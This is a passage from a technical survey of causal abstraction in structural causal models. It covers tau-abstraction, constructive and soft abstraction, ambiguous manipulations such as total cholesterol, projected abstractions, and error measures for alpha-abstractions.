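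The trouble is that ω changes the interventions while τ leaves the states alone. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive the intervention map from τ. Write Rst(x) for the set of all states consistent with an intervention that sets some variables to x. The derived map ω_τ sends do(X=x) to do(Y=y) if

τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y)

At most one high-level intervention can satisfy this equation. If none does, ω_τ is undefined for that low-level intervention.

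In the voltage model, for example, do(V=3) is consistent with the states (X, V) = (0, 3) and (1, 3). These become (0, 1) and (1, 1) at the high level, exactly the states where Y = 1, so ω_τ maps do(V=3) to do(Y=1). In the pair of models above, ω_τ maps do(X1=0) to do(X1=0). In the model without a causal link, X2 still depends on its own noise, so the outcomes no longer agree.

Another example shows that τ should be surjective, meaning that every high-level state should correspond to at least one low-level state. Take any model and add a variable X* that affects all the others. When X* = 1, the other variables behave as before, and when X* = 0, they follow arbitrary new functions. Let τ map each state of the original model to the same state with X* = 1 added. The larger model is then a uniform transformation of the original, because its noise distribution can make X* = 1 certain. But the larger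 model is supposed to be a summary, and it contains more detail than the original. Requiring τ to be surjective rules this out, since no state of the original model maps to a state with X* = 0. It also rules out the constant map between the wire and the weather.

Beckers and Halpern combine these repairs in the definition of a τ-abstraction, which has three conditions:

- τ is surjective.
- There is a surjective noise map compatible with τ.
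- The allowed high-level interventions are exactly those that ω_τ produces from the allowed low-level ones.

The noise map has to be surjective because the high-level model could otherwise have noise states with no low-level counterpart. For example, the bit-reversing τ from earlier, used in the opposite direction, maps a dry day to (1, 1) on the wire and a rainy day to (0, 0). A compatible noise map exists when doing nothing is the only intervention, but the weather has two noise states and the wire has four, so the map leaves out the states where the wire flips its bit. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) also lists as a separate requirement that the low-level model have at least as many noise states as the high-level one.

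A τ-abstraction relates two deterministic models and their lists of interventions, and its definition uses no probabilities. Every τ-abstraction is also a uniform transformation.

### Two lights and an override switch

The list of allowed interventions can still be too short. If it contains only the empty intervention, a model with X = U and Y = X is a τ-abstraction of a model with Y = U and X = Y. The causal arrows in the two models point in opposite directions, but without intervention, X and Y both equal U in each model.

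Strong abstraction removes this freedom by requiring that every high-level intervention have a low-level counterpart and that the models agree after every low-level intervention for which ω_τ is defined. The reversed arrow then fails because do(X=1) changes Y in one model but not in the other.

Beckers and Halpern use a three-variable example to show how demanding this is. One can picture it as two lights, each with its own switch, and an override that turns both on. The switches are X1 and X2, the override is X3, and each equals its own noise bit. The high-level model contains only the two lights, Y1 = W1 and Y2 = W2, and the state map is

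τ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 or x3, x2 or x3)

where "or" gives 1 if either bit is 1. Consider do(X3=0), which disables the override. The two switches remain free, so the lights can still be in any of their four states. This is also true when nobody intervenes, so ω_τ sends both do(X3=0) and doing nothing to doing nothing.

But disabling the override changes how often the lights are on. The table shows the probabilities when the three noise bits are independent fair coins.

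| State of the lights | Doing nothing | do(X3=0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| (0, 1) | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| (1, 1) | 5/8 | 1/4 |

The high-level model has only one distribution without an intervention, so it cannot give (0, 0) a probability of both 1/8 and 1/4, even if W1 and W2 are correlated. More generally, if the three noise bits are 0 with probabilities a, b and c, both lights are off with probability abc without an intervention and ab after do(X3=0). If a and b are positive, these are equal only when c = 1, which means the override is never on.

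A single noise state is enough to show the conflict. If both switches are off and the override is on, both lights are on. After do(X3=0), both lights are off. The noise map sends this noise state to one high-level noise state, which would have to produce both outcomes without any intervention.

Changing the list of interventions can fix the problem. Suppose every allowed low-level intervention includes do(X3=0), so doing nothing is no longer allowed. Each light then depends only on its own switch, and a noise map that drops U3 gives a τ-abstraction. Doing nothing at the high level now corresponds to disabling the override at the low level.

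Another of their examples fails for the same reason. The low-level model contains an object's velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level model contains its kinetic energy mv²/2 and its potential energy 9.81mh. Fixing the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so ω_τ maps do(M=2) to doing nothing. But if all three quantities start at 1, do(M=2) raises the kinetic energy from 0.5 to 1 and the potential energy from 9.81 to 19.62. The energy model is still a useful τ-abstraction if the only interventions are doing nothing and setting all three quantities at once.

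Sometimes high-level variables can't be set independently of each other. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and a high-level model that counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. No low-level intervention can fix one count while leaving the other free to take any value, so the high-level model is not a strong abstraction.

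### One group of variables for each summary

A strong abstraction is constructive when each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables, as happens in many practical cases. The groups cannot overlap, and some low-level variables can be left out. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) calls it the most common type.

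Beckers and colleagues use El Niño as an example. The low-level variables are wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many places in the equatorial Pacific. The high-level model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and El Niño is one value of the temperature variable. Many interventions on the wind speeds correspond to the same high-level intervention. An earlier study learned such a model from climate data, but the model's predictions matched the low-level system only approximately.

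The definition causes trouble when variables can take any real value. In the linear model with averages, fixing X1 at 3 leaves X2 free, so the mean can still be any number. ω_τ therefore maps do(X1=3) to no intervention, although do(X1=3) changes the distribution of the mean. Beckers and Halpern say that in this model ω_τ is defined only for interventions on whole groups, and they class the averages as a constructive abstraction. This would be right if the variables had finite ranges, because fixing X1 would then rule out some values of the mean without determining it. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, avoid the problem by requiring agreement only after interventions on whole groups.

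Schooltink and Zennaro prove that constructive abstractions are equivalent to abstractions in another framework, which uses separate maps for variables and for their values. Results about one can therefore carry over to the other.

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under some minor technical conditions. John Wentworth doubts this in his online review *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. He withdrew his first counterexample, in which a fluid summarises a collection of particles, because it turned out not to be a τ-abstraction. His second scrambles the order of some variables, and τ unscrambles them.

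A two-bit version can be checked by hand. The low-level model has a switch S and two outputs, A and B. If S = 0, then A = U1 and B = U2. If S = 1, then A = U2 and B = U1. The high-level model has Z1 = W1 and Z2 = W2, and τ uses S to undo the swap. Setting S alone affects the order of the outputs but doesn't change Z1 or Z2, and ω_τ correctly maps it to the empty intervention. Setting S and A together fixes one of the high-level variables and leaves the other unchanged. The remaining interventions also agree wherever ω_τ is defined, so this is a strong abstraction.

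It is not constructive, because τ needs S to calculate both Z1 and Z2. Wentworth was unsure whether a different τ could make his own example constructive. In the two-bit version, checking every way of grouping S, A and B shows that none works. The conjecture is therefore false unless the technical conditions exclude models like this one.

### Interventions that change a mechanism

All the interventions so far set variables to constants. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extends τ-abstraction to soft interventions, which replace a variable's function with another function. The new function can depend only on causes and noise that the old one depended on. For example, increasing the weights in a neural network is a soft intervention because it changes how the network calculates its values without fixing any of them.

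A soft intervention at one level can correspond to an ordinary intervention at the other. One of the paper's examples is a low-level model that adds two bits in binary. X3 is the carry bit, which is 1 if both inputs are 1, and X4 is the last bit of the sum, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The high-level model has Y3 = Y1 + Y2, and τ calculates Y3 as 2·X3 + X4. Now force X4 to be 1. The carry bit still depends on the inputs, so Y3 is not constant. Instead, its function becomes

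Y3 = 2·Y1·Y2 + 1

This equals 3 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. The original ω_τ has no counterpart for do(X4=1), because the values 1 and 3 together don't correspond to setting Y3 to a constant. Soft interventions therefore provide counterparts for some interventions on only part of a group.

They also make the intervention map harder to determine. Another example involves whole numbers at the low level and whether they are even at the high level:

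X1 = U1

X2 = U2·(X1 + 1)

X3 = X1·X2

If X1 is odd, X2 is even. A soft intervention replaces the last function with X3 = X1 + X2. At the high level, this could mean either "X3 is even if X1 and X2 are both even" or "X3 is even if X1 and X2 are both even or both odd". The two rules differ only when X1 and X2 are both odd, which never happens, so we cannot choose between them by comparing outcomes in every noise state.

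Massidda and colleagues solve this by comparing the functions themselves. Their soft abstraction requires that, for every low-level endogenous state x, every noise state u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(F_i(x, u)) = G_ω(i)(τ(x), τ_U(u))

Here F_i and G_ω(i) apply each variable's function once, after the intervention, to the state they receive. The model may never reach the state x on its own. For example, X1 and X2 can both be odd in x. The sum of two odd numbers is even, so the second rule is correct. The paper proves that this condition makes the intervention map unique. When each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, the paper also gives a formula for the new high-level function. The formula computes the function's output by choosing low-level values that match the high-level inputs, applying the changed low-level functions, and summarising the result.

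Soft abstraction can rule out a high-level model that merely drops an intermediate variable. Massidda and colleagues state that soft abstraction is equivalent to τ-abstraction when all interventions set variables to constants, but their appendix proves only that soft abstraction implies τ-abstraction. The converse fails for a chain of two variables. Let X1 = U and X2 = X1, and let the high-level model contain only Y = U, with τ keeping X2 and dropping X1. If the allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting X2, this is a τ-abstraction. But soft abstraction also tests states where X1 differs from U. Applying the functions once then gives X2 the old value of X1 and gives Y the value of U, so soft abstraction fails.

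### When matching distributions is enough

Beckers and Halpern concede that their two models, despite having different causal links, work the same way under the allowed interventions. They expect weaker relations to suit some applications better than the stricter definitions do, but their theory doesn't determine which relation suits which application.

Matching distributions is enough if the noise distribution stays the same and a modeller only wants to predict the probabilities of outcomes after the allowed interventions. The prediction is then correct by definition, whatever happens in individual noise states. Suppose nobody uses the override in the example with two lights. Doing nothing and do(X3=0) then give the same probabilities, and the two-light model is correct for both. If someone starts using the override, the noise distribution changes and the model becomes wrong.

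The weaker relation is also easier to test. In most natural systems, researchers can't observe the noise state or run the system twice with the same noise, so they can estimate distributions but can't compare individual runs. They usually can't try every noise distribution either.

Later work still builds on τ-abstraction. Beckers and colleagues based their theory of approximate abstraction on it, though they note that the theory would work equally well with the weaker relations. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) relates a newer consistency condition to τ-abstraction.

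## Total cholesterol: when discarded detail becomes high-level noise

Under the definitions so far, total cholesterol is not a valid summary if people can change its two components, HDL and LDL cholesterol, separately. Doctors and researchers use it anyway, which raises the question of what a high-level model that contains it could mean.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. The researchers don't know that LDL causes the disease and HDL prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with them give different results. Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if the value it sets doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes. Setting total cholesterol to 200 is ambiguous because many combinations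 of HDL and LDL add up to 200.

### One instruction, many interventions

In the paper's numerical example, HDL and LDL are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of them is high. The population shares follow from the assumptions that 20 per cent of people have high HDL, that 40 per cent have high LDL, and that the two are independent.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
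|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The average risk is about 0.48. Setting everyone's total to medium could lower it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, depending on how one does it.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to report the effect: give the whole range, put a prior probability on the underlying combinations, answer "can't tell", or give a single number such as 0.1. They consider the single number misleading unless it comes with a warning that other results are possible. But a randomised trial produces a single number. If it uses one drug, it measures the effect of that drug's particular mix of HDL and LDL, and its results don't show that another drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect.

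A summary can be adequate for one outcome but not for another. In a second version of the example, both medium combinations give a heart disease risk of 0.3, so the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is determinate. Its effect on another disease, which HDL causes, still depends on the mix.

Ambiguity also weakens what researchers can learn from observational data. If manipulations are assumed to be unambiguous, one of the reliable conclusions Spirtes and Scheines list for the first version is that total cholesterol has no effect on the disease caused by HDL. Once ambiguity is allowed, the answer becomes "can't tell", because changing the total may involve changing HDL.

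Putting probabilities on the combinations does give a single answer, but the answer depends on the population. Suppose that a total of 200 can arise in two ways, with risks of 0.1 and 0.5 (the numbers are invented). If 40 per cent of the people with this total have the first combination and 60 per cent have the second, the average risk is

0.4·0.1 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.34

In a population where the shares are 80 and 20 per cent, it is

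0.8·0.1 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.18

Although the biology is the same in both populations, the high-level link between total cholesterol and heart disease differs because it depends on how common each low-level combination is.

### The abstract invariance condition

The abstract invariance condition forbids such cases. It applies when each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables. Take any two low-level states v1 and v2 with τ(v1) = τ(v2). For every noise state u and every group i, the condition requires

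τ_i(F_i(v1, u)) = τ_i(F_i(v2, u))

Here F_i applies the functions of the variables in group i once, and τ_i summarises the result. In words, two states can share a summary only if they have the same effect on every other summary.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* shows how total cholesterol violates the condition. In its model, HDL and LDL are each 0 or 1. A person gets heart disease if LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, except that a noise bit reverses the outcome 10 per cent of the time. The combinations (HDL, LDL) = (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have a total of 1, but the first gives a risk of 0.9 and the second a risk of 0.1. When the noise bit doesn't reverse the outcome, the first combination causes the disease and the second doesn't. No τ-abstraction can exist, because the high-level model would have to give both outcomes after the same intervention in the same noise state.

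The invariance condition applies to each noise state, so it is stricter than requiring equal risks. Suppose both combinations had a risk of 0.3, but one harmed people whose uniform noise value u was below 0.3 and the other harmed people whose u was above 0.7. The effect would be determinate in Spirtes and Scheines's sense, but the invariance condition would fail.

The condition is also hard to check, because researchers rarely know the true low-level functions. Methods that compress data can easily violate it, since any discarded detail may affect something later.

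### Abstraction for chosen questions

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) point out that earlier definitions can test whether one given model is an abstraction of another, but in practice neither model is available. A researcher usually has limited low-level data and wants to learn a high-level model that answers particular questions correctly. Xia and Bareinboim therefore relax the definition of abstraction to let it apply to a single level of causal question, or to a single query.

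One way to build high-level variables is to group low-level variables and then group their values. In a study of restaurant meals and body mass index, for instance, carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P) form one group. Amounts that give the same value of 4C + 9F + 4P then count as the same value of a new variable, calories. Variables outside every group, such as the restaurant, are left out of the high-level model.

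A high-level query is a request for the probability of a high-level outcome, possibly after interventions. The high-level model is an abstraction for the query if it gives the same probability as the pushforward of the low-level distribution through τ. The same model may be correct for one causal effect and wrong for another.

The threshold wire, for example, is an abstraction of the voltage model for the first two levels of causal question but not for the third.

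Requiring agreement on every counterfactual query is nearly equivalent to the run-by-run definition. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* restates the earlier paper's result that two models agree on all these queries exactly when each can be replaced by a model with the same counterfactual distributions such that the new high-level model is a constructive τ-abstraction of the new low-level one.

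Choosing a query does not remove the ambiguity in total cholesterol. A high-level model can give a risk of 0.9 or 0.1 after do(total=1), but either answer is correct for only one of the two low-level interventions.

### Moving the lost detail into the noise

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* resolves this by redefining high-level interventions. Setting a summary to a value now corresponds to drawing at random from the low-level interventions that produce that value. The detail the summary discards becomes exogenous noise in the high-level model.

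The paper's main example has two insurance companies that sell three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive, and a data scientist wants to record only whether a plan is cheap.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales, first company | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of sales, second company | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a claim is approved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

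"Give this customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous because the two cheap plans have very different approval rates. The high-level model is built in four steps:

1. Keep the low-level noise, and take the high-level variables and values from the groupings.
2. Split each low-level variable into a part that the summary keeps and a part that it discards. Here the kept part is whether the plan is cheap, and the discarded part is which cheap plan it is.
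3. Add the discarded part to the noise. Give it the distribution that it has in the low-level model among cases with the same summary and the same direct causes.
4. Build each high-level function by recombining the two parts of its inputs, applying the low-level functions and summarising the result.

At the first company, four out of five cheap plans are plan 1, so its customers' approval probability after do(plan=cheap) is 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the reverse proportions, so the probability there is 0.26. The paper calls the resulting model a projected abstraction, meaning a τ-abstraction in which parts of some variables have moved into the noise.

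In the cholesterol model, the two combinations of HDL and LDL with a total of 1 are equally likely whatever a person's diet, so the same construction gives a risk of 0.5 after do(total=1). This is the average of the risks for the two combinations, 0.9 and 0.1, and no single setting of HDL and LDL produces it.

### Choosing the weights

The third step depends on a choice of weights, and the paper discusses several options. Always using the most or least favourable low-level intervention is probably not what someone asking about cheap plans has in mind. Equal weights make little sense if one plan is much more common than the other.

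Another option is to let each customer keep the cheap plan they would have bought anyway. This doesn't cover customers who would have bought the expensive plan. It also lets the noise behind a customer's choice of plan affect the claim directly, so that noise becomes a confounder, a hidden common cause of the plan and the claim.

Using the proportions in the whole population avoids these problems but doesn't account for which company a customer uses. Customers of the two companies would have the same approval probability after do(plan=cheap), even though the first company mostly sells the better cheap plan. The weights therefore depend on the direct causes of the summarised variable. If that variable also shares hidden causes with other high-level variables, the weights depend on those causes too.

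### Which questions carry over

According to the paper's first theorem, a projected abstraction agrees with the low-level model on every high-level query, including counterfactual ones. This appears not to hold for queries that combine what actually happened with what would have happened after an intervention.

If a customer of the first company already has a cheap plan, do(plan=cheap) changes nothing for them in the high-level model, so an approved claim would still be approved. At the low level, the intervention draws a cheap plan again, regardless of which one the customer had. A customer with plan 1 may therefore get plan 2 and have an approved claim rejected. Among the first company's customers with cheap plans, the probability that a claim is approved in reality but would be rejected after the intervention is about 0.13 at the low level and 0 at the high level.

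Letting customers keep their existing cheap plan would remove this mismatch, but it would bring back the confounding that the paper's setup is meant to avoid. The example also shows that the high-level noise is a fresh draw with the right probabilities, not a record of the detail discarded in a particular run. The probability of approval among cheap-plan customers is still correct for each company, with or without the intervention.

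### Extra arrows in the causal graph

So far, the construction has required a complete low-level model. A researcher who has only data also needs assumptions about what causes what, usually expressed as a graph. An arrow from one variable to another indicates a direct effect, and a double-headed arrow indicates shared hidden causes. A query is identifiable if the graph and the available data determine its answer.

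In the low-level insurance graph, company → plan → claim, the company affects claims only through the plan, so it makes no difference once the plan is fixed. But in the high-level model, the company still makes a difference when the plan is fixed as cheap (0.74 versus 0.26), so the high-level graph needs an arrow from company to claim.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* gives three rules for adding such arrows. They apply to any variable X that merges values with different effects on the variables it causes:

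- If Z → X → Y, add Z → Y, because Z carries information about the lost detail of X.
- If Z and X share hidden causes and X → Y, add double-headed arrows between Z and Y and between X and Y.
- If X causes both Z and Y, add a double-headed arrow between Z and Y, because the same lost detail affects both.

The rules are applied repeatedly until they add nothing new. The paper proves that the resulting graph contains the arrows needed in general and no others. It also proves that a low-level query is identifiable across the abstraction exactly when standard methods can identify its high-level counterpart from this graph and the summarised data.

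For the insurance example, the standard method is to calculate the approval rate for cheap plans at each company and average over the companies:

0.7·0.74 + 0.3·0.26 = 0.596

The 0.7 is the first company's share of customers. The paper's main text introduces the model with a share of 0.5, which would give an answer of 0.5, but its calculation uses the 0.7 from the appendix.

The extra arrows can make a causal effect impossible to identify from the data. Suppose the data record each customer's hospital instead of their insurance company, and the unrecorded company influences both the hospital and the plan. The effect of each individual plan on claims is still identifiable, because plan and claim have no hidden common cause. But if we merge the two cheap plans, the second rule adds a double-headed arrow between plan and claim, and the effect of a cheap plan is no longer identifiable in general.

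### Experiments with images

The paper tests the extra arrows on images of handwritten digits. Odd digits are red 90 per cent of the time and even digits are blue 90 per cent of the time. Blue images are light with probability 0.7, and red ones with probability 0.3. A label gives the image's colour, red or blue, and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The high-level model keeps the digit and the label but reduces the image to light or dark, which discards the colour that the label depends on.

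The query is the probability that the label is "red" if the digit is 0 and the image is forced to be light. The experiment's settings imply a true answer of about 0.136, since a light image of a 0 is almost always blue. If the graph has no arrow from digit to label, the answer is 0.34 for every light image regardless of the digit, and more data can't correct that error.

The researchers trained three neural causal models, in which neural networks compute each variable from its causes and random noise. One model used the full images. The other two used the high-level variables, one with the extra arrow and one without it. Over ten trials, the error of the model without the arrow did not fall towards zero as the sample grew. The other two models improved with more data, and the high-level model with the arrow had a lower error than the image model, which worked with much higher-dimensional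 data.

A second experiment generates images of coloured digits. Each digit has its own colour 90 per cent of the time, so 0s are usually red and 5s are usually cyan. Observing a 0 should produce mostly red 0s, and forcing the digit to be 0 should produce 0s of every colour. Asking what an image of a 5 would have looked like had the digit been a 0 should usually produce a cyan 0.

An ordinary image generator handled only the first query. The method from *Neural Causal Abstractions* handled all three when it represented each image with 16 numbers, but failed when it used a single bit. The new method draws the missing detail at random instead of trying to reconstruct it from the representation, and it produced suitable images even with one bit. In another test, with representations of 1 to 256 bits, the older method's images improved as the representation grew, while the new method's images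 were good at every size.

The one-bit result is less surprising than it sounds because the random draw also depends on the image's direct causes, the digit and its colour, so the bit doesn't have to encode either. The paper shows sample images but no numerical score for their quality, so readers have to judge the comparison by eye.

### A stable mechanism or a population average

Causal models are useful partly because their mechanisms stay the same when other parts of the system change. One objection to projected abstractions is that they lose this stability. Suppose the first company stops selling plan 2 and sells more of plan 1 instead. The approval probability for its customers after do(plan=cheap) rises from 0.74 to 0.9, although each plan works as before and the company sells the same number of cheap plans. Someone who records only the company, the price category and the claim would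 see the effect of cheap plans change for no visible reason.

Technically, the high-level function for claims stays the same and only the noise distribution changes. This doesn't help with prediction, because one can't foresee the change from the high-level variables.

For a stated population, the low-level model determines what would happen if each customer received a cheap plan, drawn in the proportions in which their company currently sells them. The high-level model gives the same result. It also remains correct after some changes. For example, if the first company's share of customers grows from 0.5 to 0.7, the probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26 still hold, and reweighting them gives the new average of 0.596. But the high-level model fails when the mix of cheap plans within a company changes.

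This reply is convincing for a policy that resembles the random draw, but a new cholesterol drug may not resemble it. In the invented example with risks of 0.1 and 0.5, a drug that always produces the first combination gives a risk of 0.1, whatever the average is among people who already have a total of 200. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* accepts that some uses may need different weights. If researchers know how often a drug produces each combination, they can use those proportions as the weights. If they don't, they can only say that the risk lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

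## Smoking, tar and cancer: abstraction with stochastic matrices and a measured error

A model of total cholesterol with fixed weights is correct for one mix of diets or drugs. Anyone who uses it for other mixes needs to know how far off its predictions can be. Eigil Rischel's *The Category Theory of Causal Models* (2020) introduced α-abstractions and a measure of their error. α-abstractions cover models with finitely many variables that each take finitely many values, so stochastic matrices can represent both the mechanisms and the maps between models.

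The usual example is lung cancer. In the low-level model, smoking causes tar deposits in the lungs, and tar causes cancer. The high-level model omits tar, so smoking causes cancer directly.

### What an α-abstraction consists of

An α-abstraction has three parts:

- A set of relevant low-level variables. In the example, smoking and cancer are relevant and tar is not.
- A map from the relevant variables to the high-level variables. Several low-level variables can go to the same high-level variable, and every high-level variable must have at least one.
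- A value map for each high-level variable. It turns the values of the low-level variables in a group into a value of the high-level variable, and it must reach every high-level value.

Together, the value maps serve as τ, with one map for each group. Schooltink and Zennaro proved this framework equivalent to constructive abstraction. As Zennaro notes in his review, the map between variables does not constrain the arrows, so the high-level graph could drop or even reverse a causal link. Only comparing interventional distributions can rule out such a model.

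### The two routes as matrix products

Suppose that 20 per cent of non-smokers and 80 per cent of smokers have tar in their lungs, and that 10 per cent of people without tar and 60 per cent of people with it get cancer (the numbers are invented). The matrices for the two mechanisms are:

| Smoking to tar | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Smoker | 0.2 | 0.8 |

| Tar to cancer | No cancer | Cancer |
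|---|---|---|
| No tar | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tar | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Multiplying the matrices averages over tar. The probability of cancer is 0.8·0.1 + 0.2·0.6 = 0.20 for non-smokers and 0.2·0.1 + 0.8·0.6 = 0.50 for smokers. Call this product μ, and call the high-level matrix from smoking to cancer ν. The value maps are also matrices, A_S for smoking and A_C for cancer, with a single 1 in each row and 0 everywhere else. The two-route equation becomes

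μ·A_C = A_S·ν

The left side of the equation is the low-level route and the right side is the high-level route. In this example the value maps change nothing, so the equation reduces to μ = ν. A high-level model with cancer probabilities of 0.20 for non-smokers and 0.50 for smokers satisfies it exactly. If the model instead gives smokers a probability of 0.40, it is off by 0.1 for that group.

The value maps matter when the models distinguish different values. Suppose the low-level model has light and heavy smokers, with cancer probabilities of 0.40 and 0.50, and the high-level model has only smokers. A_S then has three rows, and the rows for light and heavy smokers are identical. The corresponding rows of A_S·ν are therefore equal, but those of μ differ. The best high-level model gives smokers a probability of 0.45, which is off by 0.05 for both groups.

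### Turning the mismatch into a number

The papers in this line of work measure the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon distance. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly a distribution q describes outcomes that really come from p:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/q(x))

The Jensen-Shannon distance compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = √(½·KL(p, m) + ½·KL(q, m))

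If a fair coin flip chooses between p and q, and an outcome is then drawn from the chosen distribution, the quantity under the root is the average information that the outcome gives about the flip. With natural logarithms, which reproduce the papers' figures, the distance runs from 0 to about 0.83. The high-level model that gives smokers a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.50 has an error of about 0.07.

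*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) compares a low-level model, in which the probability of cancer is 0.12 for non-smokers and 0.62 for smokers, with a high-level model in which the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.70. Both probabilities differ by 0.08, but the distance is 0.077 for non-smokers and 0.060 for smokers, because a shift from 12 to 20 per cent is easier to detect than one from 62 to 70 per cent. The error of the abstraction is the larger distance, 0.077.

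In general, the abstraction error is the largest distance over all interventions and all choices of which high-level variables to set and which to observe. Many of these choices add little. For example, setting cancer and observing smoking only checks whether both models have the same proportion of smokers. In practice, researchers choose the relevant pairs of set and observed variables by hand, and the error covers only those pairs.

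A small error doesn't make an abstraction useful. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas point out that a high-level model whose only variable has only one value always has zero error, because it predicts nothing. They propose adding a penalty for lost information. To compute it, they spread each high-level probability evenly over the low-level states that map to it, then measure the distance between the result and the true low-level distribution. In their example, the abstraction drops a variable for environmental stress, which affects both smoking and cancer. Its abstraction error is 0 and its information loss is about 0.44.

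### Errors that add up

Modellers often simplify a model in stages and would like to check each new version only against the previous one. Rischel and Weichwald argue in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) that an error measure should allow this. If the first step has error e₁ and the next has error e₂, the two steps together should have error at most e₁ + e₂.

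The KL divergence has no such guarantee. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners, each with 100 settings, affect a room's temperature, which has 100 levels. One simplification removes the effect of the second air conditioner, and another then removes the effect of the first. The table compares the models' predictions when both air conditioners are set to 100.

| Comparison | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance |
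|---|---|---|
| Original model and first simplification | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| First and second simplifications | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Original model and second simplification | 1.52 | 0.37 |

In the original model, the temperature is above its lowest level in 39 per cent of cases. After both simplifications, the figure is about 1 per cent (the paper prints 0.01 per cent, but its formulas give 1.2). Rischel and Weichwald also show that the total error, measured by KL divergence, can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each step is arbitrarily small.

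Their proof of the bound for the Jensen-Shannon distance compares three ways of predicting the effect of an intervention in the most abstract model:

1. Use the most abstract model directly.
2. Translate the intervention into the middle model, run that model and summarise the result.
3. Translate the intervention all the way down to the detailed model, run that model and summarise twice.

The first two predictions differ by at most the error of the later simplification. The last two differ only because the detailed model replaces the middle one in part of the calculation. This replacement introduces a difference of at most the error of the earlier simplification, and summarising afterwards cannot increase it. By the triangle inequality, the first and last predictions therefore differ by at most the sum of the two errors.

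The argument needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which the KL divergence does not, and that never increases when two distributions pass through the same Markov kernel. Total variation distance has both properties, so it would work too. In the smoking example, replacing 0.50 with 0.40 gives a total variation error of 0.1. If a later model replaces 0.40 with 0.35, the bound and the true error are both 0.15. If it replaces 0.40 with 0.45, the bound is still 0.15 but the true error is only 0.05.

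Wasserstein distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but applying a map can increase them because they depend on how far apart the outcomes are. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, a map sends two outcomes at distance 1 to two outcomes at distance 2, which doubles any earlier error between them. If no map may increase distances, the total error is again at most the sum of the individual errors. The factor ‖T‖ in DiRoCA's error bound accounts for such increases, since it is the most that the summary can stretch a difference.

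Because the error bounds can be added, they also help when testing models against reality. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game in which one player secretly flips a coin to decide whether to perform an intervention in the real system or sample its result from the model. The other player sees the result and states a probability that it is real. With a suitable scoring rule, the best average score equals the squared Jensen-Shannon distance between the model and reality. If experiments show that the distance itself is 0.10 for one model, and a simplification of that model has an error of 0.07, then we know without a new experiment that the simplified model is at most 0.17 from reality. This assumes that people carry out each high-level intervention in the way the abstraction specifies.

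### Averaging before or after the comparison

Rischel and Weichwald specify this with an intervention kernel, which gives each high-level intervention a probability distribution over the low-level interventions that implement it. The kernel translates interventions downward and replaces the upward translation in Rischel's definition. For total cholesterol, the kernel could record which diets doctors prescribe. The kernel plays the same role as the weights in a projected abstraction.

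Beckers and colleagues had already proposed a distribution over low-level interventions in their theory of approximate abstraction. Setting a room to 70°F, they observe, doesn't normally mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and knowing that the heater has a fan tells us which low-level states are likely. They also keep the noise in the calculation. Their basic distance between two probabilistic models is

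min over τ_U, max over i, of Σ_u P_L(u)·d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)))

For each noise state u and intervention i, d measures how far apart the outcomes of the two routes are. The sum averages this distance over the noise, the maximum selects the worst intervention, and the minimum selects the best noise map among those that turn the low-level noise distribution into the high-level one. With a distribution over interventions, the sum also averages over the low-level ways of carrying out each high-level intervention, and the maximum is taken over the high-level interventions. For users who care only about serious mistakes, Beckers and colleagues also define a version that measures the probability that the outcomes differ by at least a chosen amount.

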